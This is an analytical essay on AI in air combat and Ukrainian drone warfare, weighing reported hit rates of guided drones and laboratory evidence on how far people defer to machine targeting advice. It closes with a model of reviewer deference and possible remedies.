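Air combat experiments have concentrated on whether software can fly the aircraft. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight trials, run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The program had complete information about its opponent's position, which no real pilot has. In 2023, the X-62A, a modified F-16, flew the first dogfight between a human pilot and AI in real aircraft. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described close-range mock dogfights as routine for AI and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

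Intercepting another aircraft is harder when the AI must rely on real sensors. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that in April 2026 AI flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts on eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft. The flights tested whether software could reach another aircraft using that data, not whether it could decide if the aircraft should be shot down. When DARPA (2026) announced that AI had also flown a standard F-16 with a pilot aboard, the programme's manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in a real war and how far people could trust it there.

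The Air Force plans to use such software in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the service has ordered two types into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled one of these aircraft from the cockpit for the first time, according to Trevithick (2026) in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*. Both types have fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert, Anduril's YFQ-44A in July and General Atomics' YFQ-42A in November.

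The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same release, General Dale White says the aircraft can carry out the "weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses the target and the aircraft handles the steps of the launch, an arrangement that U.S. policy would classify as semi-autonomous.

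How much the pilot decides depends on the parameters. The pilot could approve an attack on one enemy aircraft within a time limit, which would be close to confirming a lock, or could approve a block of airspace and a type of aircraft and leave the software to find the targets. The Air Force has not said publicly how broad the parameters may be. In the July test the choice was apparently narrow. TWZ quotes an Anduril executive as saying that the company's software received a target track (a target's reported position and movement) and that an operator then tasked the aircraft.

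Both firings used a digital target, and Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the July missile was inert. This is a sensible way to test whether a command reaches the aircraft and whether the missile leaves it safely. But because the test team defined the target, the operator had no chance of mistaking an airliner or a friendly jet for an enemy.

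That mistake matters more at long range, where a pilot may know the target only as a symbol on a display. An F-22 has one seat, so its pilot would have to check the software's label while flying. A trial could measure how well pilots check labels by mixing mislabelled tracks with correct ones and counting how many of each they refuse to attack.

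## Guided drones in the Ukraine war

Soldiers, manufacturers and analysts have published figures for terminal guidance on cheap drones in the Ukraine war, and some of these imply that it at least quadruples the hit rate. The war involves real enemies and far more attacks than an exercise, where the organisers choose the target. But exercise organisers can record every attempt, while nobody keeps a complete public record of attacks in the war.

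### Why hand-flown drones miss

A pilot who flies an FPV drone by hand needs a working radio link until impact, and the link is most likely to fail just before then. Portable Russian jammers block signals within about 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, written after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Larger jammers cover whole stretches of the front, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by late 2024 they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story in the Christian Science Monitor.

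Even without jamming, a drone can lose its link to the pilot as it descends towards a vehicle, because buildings, trees or a hill come between them. Jajcay writes that pilots sometimes got round this by making the drone climb, pointing it at the target and hoping that momentum would carry it there. This method made it much harder to hit something as small as a doorway.

FPV drones are also hard to fly. They began as racing toys and can't really hover or fly slowly, and according to Jajcay, even experienced pilots routinely hit trees and power lines. CSIS adds that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. With that delay, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour is 22 to 33 metres ahead of where the pilot sees it.

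### What the software takes over

In an assisted attack, the pilot still flies the drone to the area and searches the video for a target. The pilot decides what an object is, marks it on the screen and confirms the lock. With a module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot flips one switch, a red square appears around the object and the software takes control. One algorithm follows the object from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. The drone carries on even if it loses its link to the pilot. While the link holds, some systems let the pilot make small corrections, for example towards a weaker part of a tank.

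Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) compare this guidance to an aircraft's autopilot taking over for the last few hundred metres in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French research institute Ifri. They note that the software varies a good deal. Basic systems follow a patch of contrast in the image without identifying it. More advanced systems use machine learning to classify the object, which helps them keep tracking it when it is partly hidden. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, says in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that his company's software can recognise a target that passes through shadows or a line of trees, where a simpler tracker would lose it.

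Object recognition also allows the pilot to mark a target less precisely. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his system had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). If he marks a point while the drone is still two or three kilometres from a car, the software adjusts the mark to the car. This is useful because a car at that distance is only a speck on the screen. But because the software chooses the exact object, it could choose the wrong one if two cars are close together.

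The software can't correct that mistake by checking whose car it is. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian systems can distinguish a tank from a person, but not yet a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

### What soldiers and manufacturers report

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of engagements from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so a crew can often use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. Bondar writes that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these rates. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, although those figures imply a gain of between 3.5 and eight times. Recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to as much as two kilometres in the best conditions.

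Azhnyuk gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure, saying that one brigade had raised its hit rate from 20 to 80 percent with his company's products, though he called the results preliminary. In September 2025, the large drone manufacturer Vyriy began mass-producing drones with The Fourth Law's module. Azhnyuk said at the time that the module had made strikes two to four times as effective, Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*. The brigade's fourfold gain is at the top of that range, so it may be one of the company's best results rather than a typical one.

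| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20 percent | 70–80 percent | Interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers |
| Azhnyuk, in the Kyiv Independent | 20 percent | 80 percent | Preliminary results from one brigade |
| Ukrainian official, in the Christian Science Monitor | 30–50 percent for most units, as low as 10 percent for new pilots | About 80 percent | Statement in July 2024, with a forecast for AI |
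| Jajcay | 43 percent | No figure | One team's own count over six months |

The figures for guided drones agree closely, but the official's 80 percent was a forecast. The official made it months before CSIS published its study, so the figures may agree partly because people repeated a number they had already heard.

Reported success rates vary much more for unguided drones than for guided ones, so the size of the gain from guidance is uncertain. CSIS puts the rate at 10 to 15 percent for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones and at 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. Guidance would therefore help a new pilot far more than an expert.

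Autonomous features could shorten pilot training, which would matter to an army short of trained pilots. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with these features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Jajcay describes a basic Ukrainian pilots' course of about five weeks. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because CSIS elsewhere describes its figure as the time needed to learn the automated functions. Someone still has to fly the drone to the target area, and a day's practice with target lock does little to teach a new pilot to tell whether a truck on the screen belongs to the enemy.

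Hit rates understate what guidance software adds if crews use it for harder missions, including attacks they would never have tried without it. Mex described a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a tank, and told Reuters that without the software "we simply could not hit it". Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian maker of guidance software, said it had enabled strikes on jammed targets that had previously not been worth the cost.

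Jajcay's count allows a rough check on whether a hit rate of 70 to 80 percent is possible. His team lost 31 percent of its sorties to enemy jamming, at least 3 percent to interference from other drones, and about 3 percent to unannounced jamming by its own side. In about 10 percent of sorties, the drone reached the target but the warhead failed. If guidance had saved every drone lost to jamming or interference, and warheads had failed at the same rate, the team's hit rate would have been about 73 percent. Correcting pilots' errors might have added a few percentage points.

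The CSIS figure is therefore possible, but this team could have reached it only if guidance had saved nearly every drone that lost its link. Terminal guidance can't do that, because a drone that loses its link before the pilot has seen the target has nothing to lock on to.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the gain

By early December 2026, no published comparison had been found of similar crews attacking similar targets in the same sector with and without guidance. Crews and commanders choose when to use a guided drone, which can bias its hit rate. CSIS notes that one widely used system works best against large targets such as tanks and artillery. If crews mostly use it on those, its hit rate will look better than it would against motorcycles. Brigades that receive new equipment first may also have better pilots. Guided drones could instead look less effective than they are if crews save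 them for the most heavily jammed targets.

The hit rate also depends on which attacks are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones. Forty are lost before the pilot finds a target. The other 60 lock on, and 45 of them hit. The hit rate is 75 percent of locks but 45 percent of launches, barely above the 43 percent that Jajcay's team achieved without guidance. CSIS reports a "target engagement success rate", which could mean hits per lock or hits per launch.

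The definition of a hit makes almost as much difference. Jajcay counts a sortie as a hit only if the drone reached the intended target and the warhead exploded. If he had counted duds as hits, his team's rate would have been about 53 percent. If he had instead added to the total the missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, it would have been 20 to 30 percent. Most of the team's sorties were also against targets that another weapon had already hit, so even an accurate hit rate is a poor measure of how much damage the drones added.

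For guided drones, CSIS describes a looser standard that operators call a "reasonable impact radius". The drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily at a point where the explosion destroys it. A crew may need a second drone to destroy a tank that the first one damaged, even if both strikes count as successes.

Vovchuk said in 2024 that crews couldn't always confirm strikes visually because jamming was so heavy around valuable targets. The company had by then delivered more than 10,000 units to drone manufacturers, and he could name three tanks that its systems had definitely destroyed, along with many strikes on supply targets. If crews make 100 guided attacks and see 40 hits and 20 misses, but can't see the other 40 results, the hit rate among known results is 67 percent. The true rate could be anything from 40 to 80 percent.

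The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* gives a much less favourable account. The Washington research group concluded in June 2025 that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but crews struggled to bring guided quadcopters within range of a target. The drones also had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

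These limits are hard to reconcile with the one-kilometre average in the CSIS study, which also describes a system that can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Different cameras could explain part of the gap. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's drone footage came from cheap analogue cameras, and a system with a better camera could recognise targets from further away. The institute's evidence is also limited, because the detailed complaints come from one manufacturer. But they concern a technology the manufacturer was developing, which makes them somewhat more credible.

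Bondar published the most favourable figures but shares some of the suspicion, suggesting in the Kyiv Independent that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones because companies need a selling point.

Ukrainian forces keep buying the modules, but that doesn't settle how much the modules help, because an army could sensibly put guidance on every drone even if the true gain were a small fraction of what the manufacturers report. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and Jajcay puts the materials for one sortie at about $500. A $70 module would raise that cost by 14 percent, so it would pay for itself if it raised his team's hit rate from 43 to 49 percent.

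### From thousands of drones to mass production

The institute's judgement about scale was out of date within about a year. In 2024, according to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. The official purchase was only part of the market, since NORDA Dynamics alone had sold more than 15,000 units of its software to drone manufacturers by November 2024. A year later, Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones.

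Production could now be far larger. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output of FPV drones at 4.5 million a year by 2025. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* reports that The Fourth Law says it can make hundreds of thousands of modules and drones a month. At 200,000 modules a month, the company could equip more than half of Ukraine's FPV drones. But this is its claimed capacity, and it may have delivered far fewer.

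In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) dates the large-scale use of guidance on short-range FPV drones to 2025. Longer-range fixed-wing drones followed, and from spring 2026 they struck Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. This fits what the institute's manufacturer had said, that guidance works better on fixed-wing drones. Axe argues that guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay.

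Russian crews evidently take the guidance software seriously. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) shows a Russian military vehicle painted in zebra-like patterns to try to disrupt the software. This is evidence that guided drones are a threat, but it doesn't measure how often they hit. No overall hit rate for guided strike drones in 2026 was publicly known by early December.

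### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also uses drones against other drones, especially the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches at cities and infrastructure. An interceptor drone has to chase its target and ram it or explode beside it. Bondar thinks software could do this much better than a person, because it can respond at once when the target manoeuvres or the wind changes.

The published totals for 2026 don't separate guided interceptors from those that a pilot flies by hand. A Ukrainian air defence commander said at the end of winter that interceptor drones accounted for 30 percent of the Russian drones destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) puts the interceptors' total at more than 3,500 by May. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones that month, and Ukraine's overall interception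 rate peaked at around 95 percent, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*.

AI may have contributed little to that peak. In 2025, Azhnyuk said that Ukrainian interceptors still relied on FPV technology and that most lacked the AI found in Merops, an American interceptor. In a combat test in 2026, a Ukrainian interceptor with AI shot down a Shahed in Kharkiv region. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that the operator selects the target with one click, and the drone then flies towards it, recognises it and guides itself in. Fedorov said that the system automated 95 percent of the engagement. That figure is the machine's share of the work in a successful attempt and doesn't measure how often attempts succeed.

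Russia responded by making its drones faster. According to Harasym and colleagues, it launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. Some can reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* reports that existing interceptors were not designed for such speeds, which make tracking and the final approach much harder.

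| Period in 2026 | Share of jet-powered drones shot down | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55 percent | Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* |
| October | About two-thirds | Katola (2026), in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* |
| One week in late November | 77 percent | Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* |
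| Early December | 80 percent | Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* |

This recovery doesn't measure AI's contribution either, because the rates cover all of Ukraine's air defences, including aircraft and missiles. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in late August that Ukraine was relying mainly on combat aircraft against the jets. A defence that uses guidance also still depends on its other communications. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that restrictions on American satellite services had exposed how much Ukraine depended on them.

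The jets made interceptors that had done well in May much less useful within two months, which shows how quickly a success rate can become outdated. The 70 to 80 percent success rate that CSIS reported for strikes in early 2025 could also have fallen as Russian forces adapted, or risen as the software improved.

Interception is also an easier case for automation than attacking vehicles, because the intended target has nobody on board. A pilot who locks on to a van on a supply road has to judge who is inside. The main danger in interception is hitting a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft.

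### After the lock

Ukraine's stated rule is that a person, not AI, must decide to strike. The pilot of a guided drone makes that decision by confirming a lock, which also determines which object the drone will hit if the tracker works. If the link then fails, the pilot can't call off the attack.

The pilot usually loses control for only a short time, but better software can lengthen it. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* cites a report from May 2026 that Ukrainian drones use machine vision for the last several hundred metres. If a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, a lock at 300 metres commits it about 11 seconds before impact. A lock at one kilometre commits it 36 seconds before, and a lock at two or three kilometres, as Mex described, more than a minute before. An early lock lets the drone pass through more jamming, but the pilot has to decide from a smaller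 image of the target and can't respond to anything that happens after it. In 36 seconds, a targeted truck could pull up beside a bus, or its crew could get out and surrender.

CSIS writes that operators can currently override the autonomous functions. But an override needs the radio link, which the pilot is most likely to lose in the conditions where autonomous guidance is useful.

A pilot who loses the link to a drone can't abort its attack, whether the drone is guided or hand-flown, and a mortar crew can't recall a shell either. But a hand-flown drone without its link will often crash or miss, whereas a guided one is more likely to complete the attack. A shell also lands near the place the crew chose, while a guided drone can follow a moving vehicle to a place the pilot never assessed, such as a petrol station or a crowded street.

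A drone can also switch to a different object after locking on to its target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The error was harmless, but if the other object had been an ambulance, the drone would have hit it even though the operator had chosen the right target.

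Armies can avoid jamming without giving up this control by using fibre-optic drones. A thin cable trailing behind the drone carries the video and the pilot's commands, so jammers don't affect it, and the pilot can steer or turn away until impact as long as the cable is intact. Both armies expanded their use of these drones while guidance software was still unreliable. According to Jajcay, a drone with ten kilometres of cable costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one with a similar range, and the cable restricts its movement and can snag. Terminal guidance is cheaper and leaves the drone free to manoeuvre, but the pilot may lose the chance to stop the attack.

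Some developers want to lock on to targets from much further away. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in which an American reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from several angles and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which had to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered and reached the car without operator intervention. The method could extend this kind of targeting to 100 kilometres or more. A drone covering that distance at 100 kilometres an hour would strike an hour after the person's decision, and the car could have a different driver by then.

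## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

The military trials measured how fast people and software worked, but not how many bad proposals people caught. Laboratory experiments can measure this because the experimenter knows the right answer and controls when the machine is wrong. In some experiments on decisions that resemble approving a strike, people deferred to worthless advice most of the time. In others, they ignored advice that would have helped them. Much of the difference may come from how well people could see the evidence for themselves.

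### Giving way to random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to pick targets in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Four had a tick, meaning enemies, and four had a tilde, meaning civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had.

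After answering, the participant heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. It couldn't process the photographs, and it disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

| | Students, with a robot in the room or on a screen | Online participants |
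|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72 percent | 65 percent |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58 percent | 67 percent |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54 percent | 41 percent |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than chance. In deciding whether to fire, they went against their first identification in 62 percent of disagreements in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second.

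Participants had reasons beyond obedience to follow the robot. They were unsure of their memories, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who didn't. The online participants also thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Someone who half remembers a symbol and believes a partner saw it clearly has good reason to follow the partner. The participants' belief about the robot was mistaken, but they had no good way to correct it because nobody told them whether their answers were right.

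The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds in 65 percent of disagreements when the machine's answer appeared in a text box, compared with 68 percent when the machine was an expressive humanoid. This makes the result more relevant to targeting software, which usually has no face. Participants changed their minds less often when their first answer had been "civilian", and also when it had been right, so they kept some independent judgement.

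Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to how militaries identify threats. The biggest difference is probably that participants had only a fading memory of a symbol to rely on, while an analyst who doubts a label can often replay the video.

In the early 2000s, Mary Cummings worked on a decision aid for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Tests of the aid revealed a potential for automation bias when operators chose new targets, and higher levels of automation didn't always improve their performance.

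### When people can check for themselves

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to use the shape of an aeroplane's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more in which part of the aeroplane was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which they could check against their own judgement before keeping or changing their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

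Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. It was an estimated 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

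But the curve includes changes of mind after both right and wrong advice, so it shows that people with a strong AI background changed their answers less often, not that they were better at judging when to change them. The participants were also poor at the task, so they had little reason to defend a first answer. In practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden, they got only 53 percent right, when guessing would have given 50 percent.

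Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They estimate, using a statistical model, that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice 8 percent of the time and civilians 18 percent in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

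These rates are hard to compare with those in the robot experiment, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right and the civilians 52 percent. If they were as accurate under time pressure as in practice, the cadets gave up a correct answer in about 11 percent of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and the civilians in about 35 percent. Both figures would be higher if the time limits made first answers worse, but they would probably still be well below the 58 and 67 percent in the robot experiment.

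Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people are much more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. This measure looks flawed because the paper counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI confirmed, apparently counts as having rejected the advice. The comparison covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice should have been right in about 258 of them, and by this measure the cadets rejected it in 229 of those.

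The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is more credible, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain it. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians took the survey three years earlier than the cadets, before most people had used a chatbot.

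A third experiment gave people a much better view. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 for *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips, which lasted about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and eventually pulled out a rifle, handgun, camera or phone. The trainee could shoot or hold fire. Some clips had correct labels like those recognition software produces, some had wrong labels, and some had none.

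The labels made no statistically significant difference, even in a second round with darker, blurrier clips. In the clear clips from one of the two settings, trainees decided correctly 79 percent of the time with correct labels, 78 percent with none and 76 percent with wrong ones.

Wrong labels didn't mislead the trainees much, but correct labels didn't help them either. In half the clips from that setting, the stranger held an unusually shaped camera instead of a rifle. The researchers estimate from their model that trainees facing a uniformed stranger in a clear clip made the right decision 94 percent of the time if he held a rifle and 32 percent if he held the camera. Many shot a person who posed no threat, although a correct label could have told them what he was holding. They also remained confident when they were wrong.

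With 81 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the blurred clips, for example, the model's estimate of correct decisions about the rifleman was 87 percent with wrong labels and 70 percent with no labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. More trainees said the labels had influenced them when the picture was poor.

The labels may have had little influence because the trainees could watch the stranger's hands for themselves. Across the three tasks, people deferred to the machine most when they had only a memory to rely on, less when they had a partly hidden picture, and hardly at all when they had a video. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the tasks also differed in other ways. It fits the idea that a reviewer needs evidence that has not passed through the software. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical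 Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that their briefing may have reduced the labels' influence by warning the trainees that the software could be wrong. That may be a weaker explanation, because people still followed the robot after it gave a similar warning.

### Serving personnel and simulated strikes

The experiments closest to a real strike approval come from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross describe two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica they built of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to rely on software even when it deserves trust.

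*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

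The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. But the experiment compared two sources of advice and did not test whether people catch bad advice. If officers approved 90 percent of the strikes that colleagues proposed and 80 percent of those that software proposed, they would be averse to the software but might still approve most of its mistakes. Closing the gap between the approval rates is an improvement only if the software deserves as much trust as the colleagues.

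Surveys also suggest that officers are cautious about AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, questioned officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions. They trusted it more when its purpose wasn't lethal, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, found that no one with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. However, people may not notice their own automation bias. Holbrook's participants said they took the task seriously, and their behaviour towards civilians suggests they did, but they still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

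No decision in these experiments could kill anyone. Real stakes might make people examine the evidence more carefully, or might make them welcome a machine that shares the blame, a tendency that Dobos and colleagues call "moral buffering". The experiments were also short. A reviewer who has already approved 200 sound proposals that day may read the next one differently from a volunteer on the fifth of ten.

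Laboratory machines also make far more mistakes than a military would accept. In the robot and aeroplane experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave alert participants many chances to become suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If that applies to targeting, people may defer more to a reliable system in the field than participants did to the machines in these experiments.

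The aeroplane experiments also tested only whether people followed wrong advice. People can also err by failing to act when the software gives no warning. A reviewer who expects the software to flag every school near a target may not check for schools when no flag appears.

### What giving way does to a review

Deferring to the software can look good in the statistics while removing most of the benefit of having a reviewer. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are valid and 100 are wrong. A reviewer studies each file and at first judges 70 percent of each kind correctly, and so would refuse 70 of the wrong targets but also 270 of the valid ones.

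Since the software has nominated every target, a reviewer who wants to refuse one is disagreeing with the software. Suppose the reviewer gives way in 60 percent of those 340 disagreements, a rate close to the one in the robot experiment, and does so equally often whether the refusal would have been right or wrong.

| | No review | Reviewer never gives way | Reviewer gives way in 60 percent of disagreements |
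|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets refused | 0 | 70 | 28 |
| Valid targets refused | 0 | 270 | 108 |
| Valid targets approved | 900 | 630 | 792 |
| Wrong targets approved | 100 | 30 | 72 |
| Correct decisions in total | 900 | 700 | 820 |

Deferring to the software raises the number of correct decisions from 700 to 820, because the software is right in 270 of the 340 disagreements. But the reviewer then catches only 28 of the 100 wrong targets instead of 70. The share of approved targets that are wrong rises from 4.5 percent to 8.3 percent, close to the 10 percent the army would get without any review.

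In general, let *a* be the reviewer's initial accuracy, *m* the software's accuracy and *d* the share of disagreements in which the reviewer defers to the software. Overall accuracy is *a* + *d*(*m* − *a*), so deference raises it whenever the software is more accurate than the reviewer. The share of the software's errors that the reviewer catches is *a*(1 − *d*), which falls as deference increases, however accurate the software is. In the example, *a* is 0.7, *m* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.6, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.82 and a catch rate of 0.28.

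If the software were right only half the time, as Holbrook's robot was, the same deference would cut overall accuracy from 70 to 58 percent. The reviewer would still catch 28 percent of the errors, but there would be 500 errors instead of 100. Deference is therefore most harmful when the software has stopped working well, perhaps because the enemy has changed its camouflage, which is also when an army most needs the reviewer.

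Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to approving a wrong target and refusing a valid one. Compared with a reviewer who never gives way, the deferential one approves 162 more valid targets and 42 more wrong ones, or about four more valid targets for each additional wrong one. An army might accept that ratio if the wrong targets are empty trucks, but not if they are family homes. Reviewers can often reconsider a valid target they refused, but they cannot undo a strike.

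Simply telling reviewers to trust the software less is a poor remedy, because they would catch more errors but also block more valid targets. It would be better for them to give way selectively. On these figures, a reviewer who gave way in 70 percent of disagreements when the software was right and 40 percent when it was wrong would refuse 42 wrong targets instead of 28, and 81 valid ones instead of 108. Holbrook's participants did this to a small extent, holding firm more often when their first answer had been right.

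### Remedies

One common proposal is to make people judge a target before they see the software's advice. Holbrook's participants did this in every round, and most still reversed their judgment when the robot's advice contradicted it. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so judging first may have helped somewhat, but it wasn't enough. Holbrook and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people planned healthy meals. Steps that forced them to think, such as a period of deliberation before the advice arrived, reduced overtrust.

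Recording the first judgement may be more useful than only asking for it, because an army could then send each disagreement to a second person who doesn't know what either the software or the first reviewer concluded. In the example, 340 files would get a second review. If the second reviewer is also right 70 percent of the time, makes independent errors and has the final say on those files, the army refuses 49 wrong targets and 81 valid ones. Again, this is better on both counts than having one reviewer who defers to the software. It requires 340 extra reviews, and it works less well if both people misread the same blurred image.

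Another option is to mix known mistakes into the queue. If people become complacent because an aid is almost always right, this could keep them alert. It would also measure how well they check. If reviewers refuse 14 of 50 planted mistakes, the army can roughly estimate that they catch 28 percent of errors, provided that the planted mistakes resemble real ones. The system would have to keep any planted target that a reviewer approved from reaching a weapon.

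None of these experiments tested planted errors as a remedy, but the Australian trainees' reactions suggest a drawback. Many said that after spotting the first wrong label, they stopped trusting the software in later clips. Reviewers who react that way to a planted error would pay less attention to the software's correct warnings. Telling them afterwards which errors were planted, and how often the real software errs, might limit this loss of trust.

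The evidence for training comes mainly from comparing cadets with civilians, which cannot separate the effect of training from differences in who attends West Point. Trainees can also pick up the software's errors by practicing with it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased aid on a civilian classification task kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and the errors spread to ambiguous cases. Trainees therefore need to learn the right answer to each practice case from a source other than the software.

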